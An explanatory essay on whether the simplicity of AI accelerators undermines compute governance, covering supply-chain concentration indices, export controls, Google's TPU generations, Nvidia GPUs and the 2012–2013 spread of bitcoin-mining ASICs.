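# Whether the simplicity of AI chips undermines control of the computing supply chain

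## What a compute chokepoint is, and the argument that simple chips weaken it

Compute governance means governing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling access to computing hardware or tracking who has it. For example, the United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China. More ambitious proposals would register every advanced AI chip in the world. All of these measures depend on the fact that the best AI chips pass through a few firms in a few countries, and that governments can give those firms orders.

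One objection is that AI chips are simple and repetitive, closer to bitcoin-mining chips than to a laptop processor. Tiny teams designed bitcoin-mining chips within months in 2012 and 2013. If many parties could do the same for AI, controlling today's few suppliers might matter little. The strength of this objection depends on which steps in making a chip are easy, and for whom.

### From a design to a server

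Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned as a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using data to produce a model, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, which repeatedly multiplies and adds numbers arranged in grids. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes the work as "identical, predictable, independent calculations", which means that a chip can do a great many of them at once.

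An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly for this arithmetic. Some are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind Nvidia sells, which were first made for drawing images. Others, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for one kind of task. CSET estimates that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors.

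To make an accelerator, engineers first decide what circuits the chip will contain and lay them out with electronic design automation software, because nobody could place billions of components without it. They then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The money the company spends up to that point on designing the chip and preparing its production is called the non-recurring engineering cost (NRE). It is the same whether the company sells a thousand chips or a million.

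Most designers of AI chips hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea or SMIC in China. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, put the cost of a single advanced plant at up to $20 billion. The foundry uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers, a process called lithography. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light is the older method. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength and draws finer patterns, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name in nanometres (28 nm, 7 nm, 3 nm). A smaller number means denser and more efficient transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Some chips on any wafer are faulty, and the yield is the share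 that work.

A chip that multiplies quickly is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Makers therefore place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the logic chip that does the calculations. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the logic chip and the memory stacks into one closely wired unit. Server makers then mount these packaged accelerators on boards, and data centres link thousands of them together.

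### Three tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint was originally a narrow passage such as the Strait of Hormuz or the Suez Canal. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* extends the term to places where globalisation has concentrated production. AI hardware needs a narrower definition. A compute chokepoint is a step in making AI chips that meets three conditions: few suppliers can perform it, a customer cut off from them cannot quickly find or build a replacement, and a government can exert control through it.

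Economists have a standard yardstick for the number of suppliers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each supplier's share of the market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. Suppose three companies sell all the world's high-bandwidth memory, with shares of 50, 33 and 18 percent (which add up to 101 because of rounding). The squares are 2,500, 1,089 and 324, so the index is 3,913, or about 3,900. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about two and a half.

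Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain with figures as of July 2026. These are the steps that bear on chips:

| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
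| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | share only |
| Chipmaking equipment | 70% (five firms) | share only |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | share only |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | share only |

Memory scores a little higher here than in the worked example because the largest supplier holds more of the market. The packaging score is TSMC's 90 percent share squared. Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small firms that the data group together, so the scores are, if anything, too low. They show fairly clearly that fewer firms can do the steps closer to the physical making of the chip.

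In the accelerator row, squaring the 86 percent market share gives about 7,400, which would make accelerator sales nearly as concentrated as packaging. But the index is based on current sales and doesn't measure how hard it would be for another firm to enter the market. Akimitsu repeats other economists' warning that high concentration can reflect an efficient firm winning customers. The argument from simple chips is that accelerators are such a case, and that other firms could take over the lead once they had reason to.

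That is why the speed of replacement needs a separate test. The history of EUV machines is good evidence that replacing them would be slow, since ASML's technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. In 2019 CSET named lithography equipment as the primary chokepoint in China's AI chip supply. It judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, because the machines are complex and China lacked skilled labour. Supply grows slowly even for buyers who have not been cut off. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) described AI companies rationing their services because they lacked computing power, and quoted Google's chief executive calling his company "supply constrained" while it was adding capacity.

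The steps that act as chokepoints also change over time. *China's Bid To Lead Artificial Intelligence Chip Development within the Decade* (Gullett and Bleykhman, 2020), a report from the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, placed the chokepoints at design and fabrication and treated packaging as a routine step common to all chips. Six years later, packaging scored 8,100 in Akimitsu's table.

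Gullett and Bleykhman illustrate government reach with a Dutch case. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell its most advanced machine to a Chinese customer, but after American officials objected, it decided not to renew the licence. Settling the matter took one licensing office and one firm. China also controls a chokepoint that meets all three tests. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers use. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024.

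Gallium also illustrates how a chokepoint works. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a material accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about a tenth of one percent, which nobody would notice. But without the material, the chip can't be made at all. The supplier's power therefore comes from being able to refuse to sell, and it lasts only as long as the buyer has no alternative.

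### Why compute governance leans on the chokepoints

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the classic case for governing AI through computing power. A government that wants to influence AI can try to control what goes into it: data, algorithms, skilled people or computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and once they are on the internet, taking down the original achieves little. People have civil liberties, and their talent is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large, power-hungry buildings that outsiders can detect.

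Sastry and colleagues treat the concentrated supply chain as a fourth property that strengthens the other three. For example, they propose an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a leading-edge AI chip, with auditors looking for missing chips. Because one foundry dominates production, the registry could be nearly complete from the start. It would also be small, since they estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced worldwide in 2022.

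Later proposals also rely on the concentration of chip production. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration a governance asset because new chips are easier to track when they come from few sources and inspectors would have fewer facilities to watch. The paper urges governments to preserve it, partly by controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility, and relies on TSMC's dominance in packaging to make this feasible.

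Sastry and colleagues wrote that the supply chain might not stay concentrated, and that denying a country chips gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Hwang, who called hardware a "tangible point of control" for AI policy in 2018, also warned that the advantage might not last, though mainly because future AI methods might need less computing power.

### The argument from simple chips

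The objection works by a different route, and it goes through more easily in conversation than on paper. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI accelerators are architecturally simple.
2. Simple chips can be designed outside the leading firms.
3. Bitcoin-mining chips show how fast that happens.
4. Whoever can design a chip can get it made.
5. So the chokepoints will not hold.

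No single author defends the whole chain. Different people hold different links of it, often with reservations that matter.

The case for premise 1 is the most straightforward. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, observe that machine learning uses only a fraction of the operations a GPU can perform, so much of the GPU's power and complexity is wasted. A specialised accelerator performs only the few operations machine learning needs. But a chip that performs few operations may still be hard to build well.

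Gullett and Bleykhman come close to premise 2. They thought that China's share of the AI chip market could grow if its firms kept to low-cost ASICs, which can outperform more general chips even on older process nodes, and they counted six ASIC specialists among China's ten leading chip companies as of 2018. Yet they also list design as a chokepoint, because Chinese designers relied on American design software. Hwang notes that Nvidia had published the plans of one of its own specialised accelerators, which points towards easier design. He expected this to cut costs by letting others manufacture the same accelerator.

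Premise 3 has the least support. ArnoldIT's *AI ASICs* (2025), a post on a technology blog, compares AI chips with bitcoin-mining chips but draws nearly the opposite lesson. According to the post, specialised mining chips drove out small-scale miners and left the business to large industrial farms. The post also doesn't support premise 4, since it likens Amazon's and Google's attempts to get their own chips made to moving silos of corn with a couple of pick-up trucks.

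Gupta and Reddie accept a limited version of premise 4. They write that specialised accelerators can use an older process node than GPUs, and that China can manufacture at that node without access to Taiwan. They did not conclude that controls would fail. Designing and manufacturing such chips takes expertise that a country must recruit and keep for years, the software that makes them usable is expensive, and they found it difficult to imagine Chinese investment in advanced AI chips paying off in less than a decade. Doubts about the conclusion are more common than the full argument for it. For example, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) listed five assumptions in US policy that may be flawed, including the belief that American controls will throttle China's own chip production.

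### Outside of what?

The phrase "outside the leading firms" in premise 2 is vague, and much of the argument's appeal depends on that vagueness. It could mean that chips are designed outside Nvidia, beyond the reach of the governments that impose the controls, or hidden altogether. The evidence is strongest for the first meaning, but the conclusion requires the second or third.

Outside Nvidia, premise 2 is plainly true. The big American cloud companies design their own accelerators and release a new version every one to two years, according to TrendForce research reported in I-Connect007's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence*. This weakens controls on what one designer may sell, but it does much less to weaken controls that work through factories, since *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging for frontier accelerators at comparable scale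 or yield. The cloud companies are also subject to American law, and a chip registry would have to cover a few more designers, which seems manageable.

The argument is stronger outside the reach of the controlling governments. American officials cannot forbid Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, to design a chip. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Huawei will take 62 percent of China's domestic accelerator market in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, 14 percent. The controlling governments can still withhold design software, foundry services, memory and chipmaking machines, so on this reading the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, granted that Chinese firms had had notable successes in design and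 fabrication, but called it a formidable challenge to reproduce in one country a supply chain spread over Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere. Still, a rival supply chain can weaken a control well before it matches the original.

Sastry and colleagues use the term "ghost chips" for accelerators that no government or registry knows about, after the privately made "ghost guns" that carry no serial number. They thought it would be difficult for anyone to build a factory that could make such chips anywhere near the state of the art. A foundry that under-reported its output would risk detection, because inspectors could compare its purchases of materials with the chips it declared. *How to Catch a GPU* also judges covert factories for frontier chips infeasible today, given their size and complexity. It expects covert production to become easier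 if an agreement ever has to cover less capable chips, which simpler factories can make. A small, skilled team's ability to design a chip in secret changes little, because a factory must still make the chip.

Chips made openly at a known foundry can also become hard to track once they leave it. In 2018, Hwang worried that cheap, low-power ASICs would let people run AI models on their own devices, away from the cloud companies that might notice and stop harmful use. Knowing which foundry makes the chips helps prevent this only if someone also records where they go.

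## How simple an AI accelerator is

The argument that simple chips undermine control of the supply chain starts from the claim that AI accelerators are architecturally simple. This can mean that the layout is regular, with one small circuit copied across much of the chip, or that the chip does one kind of arithmetic and little else. It can also mean that the physical engineering is easy, so that a competent team could turn the design into a working part without great trouble over heat, timing or the supply of data. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a good test case because Google has published details of its designs since 2017.

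### Multiplying on a grid

Take a tiny layer of a neural network with two inputs, 3 and 7, and four weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 7 | 3 | 2 |

Output A is 3×0 + 7×3 = 21, and output B is 3×1 + 7×2 = 17. Each of the four products is added to a running total, and engineers call a multiplication and its addition a multiply-accumulate. A real layer has a much larger table of weights, but the steps are the same.

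A systolic array does this work on a grid of identical cells. It is named after the heartbeat because data moves through the grid in regular pulses. Each cell holds one weight. On every clock tick, inputs move one cell to the right and running totals move one cell down. The numbers above come from a 2026 lecture by Reiner Pope, who worked on TPU architecture at Google and now runs the chip company MatX. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in MatX, published the lecture.

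On the first tick, 3 enters the top-left cell, which holds the weight 0. The cell computes 3×0 = 0 and passes the result down and the 3 to the right. On the second tick, 7 enters the bottom-left cell, which holds 3. It adds 7×3 to the 0 from above, and 21 leaves the grid as output A. Meanwhile, the 3 reaches the top-right cell, which computes 3×1 = 3. On the third tick, the 7 reaches the bottom-right cell, which adds 7×2 to the 3 from above and sends out 17.

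The 7 has to enter one tick late so that it meets the total coming down. This stagger costs almost nothing, because the next pair of inputs can follow immediately. Here is the same grid with a second pair, 5 and 2, one tick behind:

| Tick | Top left (weight 0) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×0 = 0 | | | |
| 2 | 5×0 = 0 | 3×1 = 3 | 0 + 7×3 = **21** | |
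| 3 | | 5×1 = 5 | 0 + 2×3 = **6** | 3 + 7×2 = **17** |
| 4 | | | | 5 + 2×2 = **9** |

With a long stream of inputs, all four cells work on every tick. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiply-accumulates per tick, but only 256 numbers enter and 256 leave. The weights stay in place for many consecutive inputs, so the chip can load them slowly, one row at a time, over a few wires.

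### Why the grid needs so little control

Pope's lecture explains why this matters by counting logic gates. To multiply two 4-bit numbers and add the result to an 8-bit total, a circuit needs 16 AND gates, which are among the smallest gates on a chip, and 16 full adders, which are among the largest. In an ordinary processor, the three inputs come from registers, small storage slots beside the arithmetic circuits, and the program can choose any slot each time. Choosing one of eight 4-bit slots takes 32 AND gates, so choosing three inputs takes 96, six times as many as the multiplication uses.

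Pope estimates that about seven-eighths of such a circuit goes to reading and writing the registers. The count is rough, since it leaves out the OR gates in the register circuitry and the bulky adders in the arithmetic. Still, the imbalance gets worse with more registers, and real processors have many more than eight. In a systolic array, each number read from the registers feeds a whole row of cells, so hundreds of multiplications share the circuitry that fetches it.

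General-purpose processors also devote a large part of each core to circuits that predict which instructions come next. When a program reaches an "if", the processor needs perhaps five nanoseconds to work out which branch to follow. Rather than wait, it predicts the answer and starts on the instructions it expects to need. Matrix multiplication has no such branches, so an accelerator's designers can leave out most of these circuits.

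The economic case for regular chips is more than forty years old. In *Why Systolic Architectures*, Kung (1982) pointed out that manufacturers seldom make special-purpose systems in large numbers, so design costs matter more than parts costs. Building a system from a few simple, repeated blocks would therefore bring "great savings". *Architecture of the PSC*, a 1983 paper on a programmable systolic chip, also described such arrays as easier to design than general machines, but noted that each array suits a narrow set of problems, so its maker usually can't spread the development cost over many units. Neural networks have largely removed that drawback, because one kind of arithmetic now has an enormous market.

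Universities can design the basic grid today. The University of Washington's *Systolic Array Matrix Multiplication Accelerator SAMMA* (2026) takes a small matrix chip as far as a full layout, with 64 connection pads around its edge and six layers of metal wiring. It also compares two versions of the cell, one of which used about 15 percent less power. Accelerators are therefore simple in the sense that their layout is regular, and the skill needed to design the repeated part is widespread.

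### Google's first TPU

Google began its chip project in 2013, after projecting that its data centres would have to double in capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The company designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The chip ran only inference and was made on a 28 nm process.

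Its core was a 256 by 256 grid running at 700 million ticks per second. Each cell does two operations per tick, a multiplication and an addition, which gives the peak speed:

256 × 256 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The chip's floor plan is strong evidence that it was simple. Buffers that hold data took 37 percent of the area, arithmetic 30 percent, off-chip connections 10 percent and control just 2 percent. The chip had about a dozen instructions, five of which were key. One 12-byte instruction could multiply a batch of 200 inputs by a full grid of weights, which takes about 13 million multiply-accumulates. To make debugging easier, the designers had the server that hosted the chip fetch its instructions.

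The TPU ran Google's own mix of workloads about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80, a GPU of the same period made on the same 28 nm process. Part of that lead came from using 8-bit integers where the K80 used 32-bit numbers. A multiplier's area grows with the product of the two numbers' lengths in bits, so halving both lengths cuts the area to about a quarter.

The short schedule hurt performance, though. Averaged over six applications, the chip reached only 23 percent of its peak speed, mostly because the grid was waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Jouppi and his co-authors modelled changes to the design and found that four times the memory bandwidth would have tripled average performance, while a larger grid of 512 by 512 cells would have slightly reduced it. For example, one application used a 600 by 600 matrix. The chip could cover it with nine 256-wide tiles in 18 microseconds,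 but four 512-wide tiles would have taken 32 microseconds because each held much more empty space.

So copying more cells, the easy part of the design, would not have helped Google. According to the same model, more time spent on circuit design might have raised the clock speed by half. The designers also had no time to include many energy-saving features, and at a tenth of its full load the chip still drew 88 percent of its full power. The project was quick but not tiny, as 75 of the paper's 76 authors worked on the TPU.

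Even so, the first TPU was fairly close to simple in all three senses. It was regular, did little besides matrix arithmetic, used ordinary memory and drew about 40 watts. But it could not train models, and the ones it ran had between 5 million and 100 million weights.

### What training adds

Like inference, training starts by running data through the network from input to output. It then compares the output with the right answer and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass needs every layer's results from the forward pass, so the chip must store them or compute them again. Training also needs more kinds of arithmetic. According to *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023), the first TPU had only basic versions of the non-matrix functions and was unfit for training. Google's second TPU, deployed in 2017, added a separate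 vector unit for these functions.

The number format also had to change. A training step often changes a weight by a tiny amount, which 8-bit integers would round away. The second TPU therefore used a 16-bit floating-point format, which stores a number much like scientific notation, with an exponent for its size and a fraction for its digits. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that range matters more than precision for neural networks. Google's format has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, while the standard 16-bit format has 5 and 10. The shorter fraction also keeps the multipliers small. The chip adds up the results in 32 bits so rounding errors don't build up over a long sum.

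The biggest change is that one chip is no longer enough. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, has a peak of about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format, so a single chip running nonstop at that speed would need more than four years. A full group of 9,216 would need about four hours. Real runs fall short of peak speed, and today's leading models take far more computation than GPT-3. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), by Google's Jeff Dean, concluded that designing for training means designing a whole computer system, including fast connections between chips.

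Google built those connections into the chip itself. In a 2025 talk, Norman Jouppi, the TPU's senior architect, called them the TPU's second key feature, after systolic arrays, and said they had 50 times the speed of Ethernet, the standard data-centre network, at a tenth of the cost. Each Ironwood chip has six such links and relays its neighbours' messages.

Faults become a serious problem at this scale. An Ironwood system contains 2,304 host processors. If each worked 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently, all would be working at once only about a tenth of the time. Google wires its chips in blocks of 64 and connects the blocks through optical switches, which use tiny moving mirrors to redirect light. When a block fails, operators route around it and bring in a spare. Jouppi and colleagues (2026) report that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips, and that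 93 percent of the system's work went towards training rather than recovering from failures.

A slightly defective circuit can produce a wrong number that degrades the model without warning. Ironwood has a test engine inside its matrix unit to catch such defects. A second mechanism repeats a random sample of vector calculations in idle moments and compares the answers, and it has found faulty chips that every other test missed. The first TPU had nothing like it, and a designer working only from a description of the grid would have no reason to include it.

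### Inference has become harder too

Inference chips are no longer easy to make, though in 2015 it was roughly right that only training chips were hard. In April 2026, Google announced separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i) for the first time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the split as an acknowledgment by Google that the two need different hardware.

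According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), the inference chip has a peak speed of 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, against 12.6 quadrillion for the training chip. But it has more high-bandwidth memory, 288 gigabytes against 216, and three times as much memory on the chip itself. Language models need that space because they store intermediate results for all the text so far and consult them for every new word.

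The networks also differ. The training chips form a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, which suits traffic between neighbours. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Many large models now have numerous specialised parts and use only a few for each piece of text, so any chip may need to reach any other. The inference chips therefore use a different network, in which a message takes at most seven steps. Both chips can do both training and inference, but each is better suited to one.

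Running a large model now takes several chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to about three bits per weight, the model takes up around 1,090 gigabytes, or the memory of four of Nvidia's newest GPUs. It has 28,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the first TPU's workload. A chip with ordinary memory and no links to other chips can still run small models, which are enough for some uses, but it is a poor substitute for the accelerators that governments most want to control.

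### What a current chip contains

Ironwood is the newest TPU that Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists as generally available. The page marks the eighth generation "coming soon". The table compares Ironwood with the first TPU and with Rubin, Nvidia's successor to its Blackwell GPUs.

| | First TPU (2015) | Ironwood (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 92 (8-bit integer) | 4,614 (8-bit floating point) | 35,000 (4-bit floating point) |
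| Matrix units | 1 | 4 | 896, much smaller |
| Pieces of silicon that do the computing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory attached to the chip | 8 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed, GB per second | 34 | 7,300 | 22,000 |
| Direct links to other accelerators, GB per second each way | none | 600 | 1,800 |
| Accelerators in one tightly linked group | 1 | 9,216 | 72 |

From the first TPU to Ironwood, peak arithmetic speed grew about 50-fold and memory bandwidth more than 200-fold. Google put more of its effort into memory, which had limited the first chip's performance.

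The claim that AI chips are simple holds up reasonably well for TPUs, if "simple" means having few functions. The 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues includes a block diagram of the second TPU that still describes every training TPU through Ironwood. Later generations mostly have more and larger copies of the same parts. The review also lists six choices that other makers of training chips have adopted, among them systolic arrays, narrow floating-point numbers, high-bandwidth memory and custom links between chips. Newcomers can read about these choices, and the review counts more than 100 start-ups that entered the field after the first TPU.

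Rubin contains much more. Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* describes hardware for moving blocks of data, dividing one GPU among several users, encrypting data in use and speeding up softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into proportions. A rival could probably skip some of this. For example, Rubin can discard half the values in one step of a language model's calculations, but Ibarra and colleagues note that Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy. Customers did not use an earlier Nvidia version of this feature because they would have had to retrain their models.

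The claim fails when it comes to physical engineering. Each of Rubin's two pieces of silicon is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and Nvidia has to join them so that they work as one chip. Ironwood draws roughly 600 watts, about 15 times as much as the first TPU, and needs liquid cooling. Timing is also difficult, because every calculation has to finish before the next tick of the clock. Designers insert extra registers to break long calculations into shorter stages, which Pope calls a huge part of the work of designing a chip. With too few registers, the clock must slow down, and with too many, there is less room for arithmetic.

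A regular layout does help a little. Ironwood's matrix unit has a spare row of cells, like the spare rows that memory makers use to rescue chips with small defects. But even after a decade of practice, Google doesn't do the physical design alone. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Broadcom had been Google's exclusive partner since 2015 and that MediaTek had now joined. A new accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy, according to the 2026 review, compared with 15 months for the first TPU. Budgets, software and the supply of memory, which no accelerator designer makes for itself, add to the difficulty.

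### GPUs have specialised too

People who argue from the simplicity of AI chips usually contrast a lean custom accelerator with a complicated GPU. The difference was large in 2015 but has shrunk since. Pope explains that Nvidia's GPUs used to do matrix arithmetic through general-purpose registers, with most of the circuit devoted to moving data. In its Volta generation, which followed the first TPU, Nvidia added Tensor Cores, small matrix units that work on the same principle as a systolic array. Pope describes a modern GPU as "a lot of tiny TPUs" spread across the chip.

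The two designs still involve different trade-offs. A TPU has a few large matrix units, which do more multiplications for each fetch of data. A GPU has many small ones, each with its own vector unit close by, so many more wires can carry data between the matrix and vector units. *How to Scale Your Model*, a guide by Google engineers, says early TPUs did far more work per dollar than the GPUs of their day, and that GPUs with Tensor Cores are now filling the same niche. It also says TPUs are less flexible, and that the bet on them would have gone badly if neural networks had changed in a way TPUs couldn't handle.

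Nvidia's recent GPUs have gained speed mainly in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* lists the speed of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, as 34 trillion operations per second in Hopper, 40 in Blackwell and 33 in Rubin. From Blackwell to Rubin, the speed of 4-bit arithmetic for AI rose by a factor of 3.5 for training and up to 5 for inference. Nvidia now does 64-bit matrix work by running the low-precision Tensor Cores several times and combining the results.

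TPUs have also become more like GPUs. They have gained more general vector units, and Google is adding direct support for PyTorch, the programming framework that many GPU users already work in. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes how Nvidia sells a chip called Groq 3 alongside Rubin, with each handling a different phase of the work. A rough comparison on a slide from Stanford CS149 (2025), a university course on parallel computing, puts GPUs at about 10 times the efficiency of a general-purpose processor and programmable accelerators such as the TPU at about 20 times. Fixed-function chips reach 100 to 1,000 times but can't be reprogrammed.

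Gupta and Reddie argued in 2023 that machine learning wastes much of a GPU's complexity. Some is still wasted, but a newcomer gains much less by removing it than Google did in 2015. At 4-bit precision, Google's TPU 8t peaks at 12.6 quadrillion operations per second, compared with Rubin's 35 quadrillion. Peak speed per chip doesn't account for price or power, so custom chips can still be the better buy for a company with enough work to keep them busy. But a small team that left out the GPU's extra parts could no longer expect a 15-fold lead to make up for weaker engineering or an older factory.

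## Bitcoin-mining chips: how they spread and how far the comparison goes

Small teams have beaten the best GPUs before, by much more than 15 times. In 2012 and 2013, a few bitcoin enthusiasts designed their own mining chips, raised money on internet forums and had machines running within months. GPU mining became unprofitable soon afterwards. This is the best historical evidence that simple chips can spread quickly, but an AI chip designer would have only some of the miners' advantages.

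### What a mining chip computes

Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks. Roughly every ten minutes, one computer on the network adds a new block and collects newly created bitcoins. To earn that right, it has to find a number, called a nonce, that passes a test. The computer inserts the nonce into the block's header, scrambles the header with a function called SHA-256, and scrambles the result with SHA-256 again. The output looks like a random 256-bit number, and the nonce wins if that number is small enough:

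SHA-256(SHA-256(header)) < 65,535 × 2²⁰⁸ ÷ difficulty

About one nonce in 4.3 billion wins at a difficulty of 1, and about one in 4.3 trillion at a difficulty of 1,000. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the target to a winning nonce, so miners try one after another. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares this to a lottery in which every hash (one run of the double calculation) is a ticket. It put the network's speed at close to 800 quintillion hashes per second, or about 480 sextillion per block. Because the network resets the difficulty about every two weeks to keep blocks arriving every ten minutes, everyone else's machines earn less when one miner plugs in a faster one.

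Bitcoin mining is close to an ideal problem for a chip designer. SHA-256 puts its input through 64 rounds of additions, fixed rotations and simple logic. The rounds must run in order, but no nonce affects any other, so a chip can test as many nonces at once as it has room for. Mining also needs almost no memory. Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues (2016) found in *ASIC Clouds* that the two SHA-256 steps made up 99 percent of the work, and the mining circuit they designed contained no RAM. Most mining chips lay out all 128 rounds end to end, like stations on an assembly line, so a new nonce enters and a finished hash leaves on every clock cycle.

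### From a forum post to a working chip

Miners started with ordinary processors, moved to GPUs in late 2010, and from June 2011 also used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. Michael Taylor, a computer architect at the University of Washington, describes how three companies then brought out mining ASICs in quick succession (Taylor 2017). His account draws largely on a forum where miners discussed hardware.

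Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, began taking orders for ASIC machines in June 2012. Prices ran from $149 to $30,000, and it took in more than $250,000 on the first day. According to the blogger mrb (2012), in *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*, it also had venture capital from unnamed investors. It chose a 65 nm process at GlobalFoundries, where the masks, the patterned glass plates used to print a chip, cost about $500,000. It planned to ship in November 2012, but the chip used four to eight times as much power as planned. Butterfly Labs had to redesign all its machines and did not clear the backlog until almost November 2013.

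ASICMiner started in early July 2012, partly because its three Chinese founders did not want Butterfly Labs to be the only seller of mining ASICs. They explained their plan on forums, answered hundreds of questions and sold shares on an online exchange. By 27 August, they had raised about $160,000. They settled the chip's specification by 22 September and taped out a 130 nm design shortly afterwards. By 14 February 2013, about seven and a half months after the project began, their machines were running at 2 trillion hashes per second.

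Avalon beat them by two weeks. In *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, mrb (2013) describes Avalon as two people in China who pre-sold 300 machines to the bitcoin community at $1,300 each, raising about $390,000. That covered the $200,000 to $300,000 it cost to develop a 110 nm chip made by TSMC. The first machine reached the bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik on 30 January 2013. mrb estimated that it was earning about $210 a day, enough to repay its price in about six days. In *Avalon* (2013), ZeptoBars examined the chip under a microscope and measured it at about 4 by 4 millimetres. It ran 282 million hashes per second, about as many as a whole AMD graphics card, on roughly 2.5 watts.

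So a very small team can design a useful chip within months for a few hundred thousand dollars. But these teams had a head start, because the first ASICs loosely followed FPGA designs that miners had been working on since 2011, and one of Avalon's founders had designed a leading FPGA board. All three companies also aimed to get a working chip out quickly, even if it was not a very good one.

Failure was common, too. Of the six projects mrb listed, only Avalon and ASICMiner had machines mining by mid-February 2013. Another, bASIC, built one or a few prototypes, ran into technical problems and lost customers to rivals, then shut down and began refunding orders. Two others only announced plans.

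### Why a 130 nm chip beat a 28 nm GPU

ASICMiner's chip used a manufacturing process several generations older than the 28 nm process behind AMD's Radeon 7970, a top GPU that many miners used, but Taylor puts the chip's energy efficiency at 40 times the GPU's. The chip computed 330 million hashes per second on 2.5 watts, or about 7.6 joules per billion hashes. The GPU needed roughly 300 joules for the same number of hashes if it drew 200 watts. Magaki and colleagues assumed it drew 285 watts, which would raise the chip's advantage to a factor of about 55.

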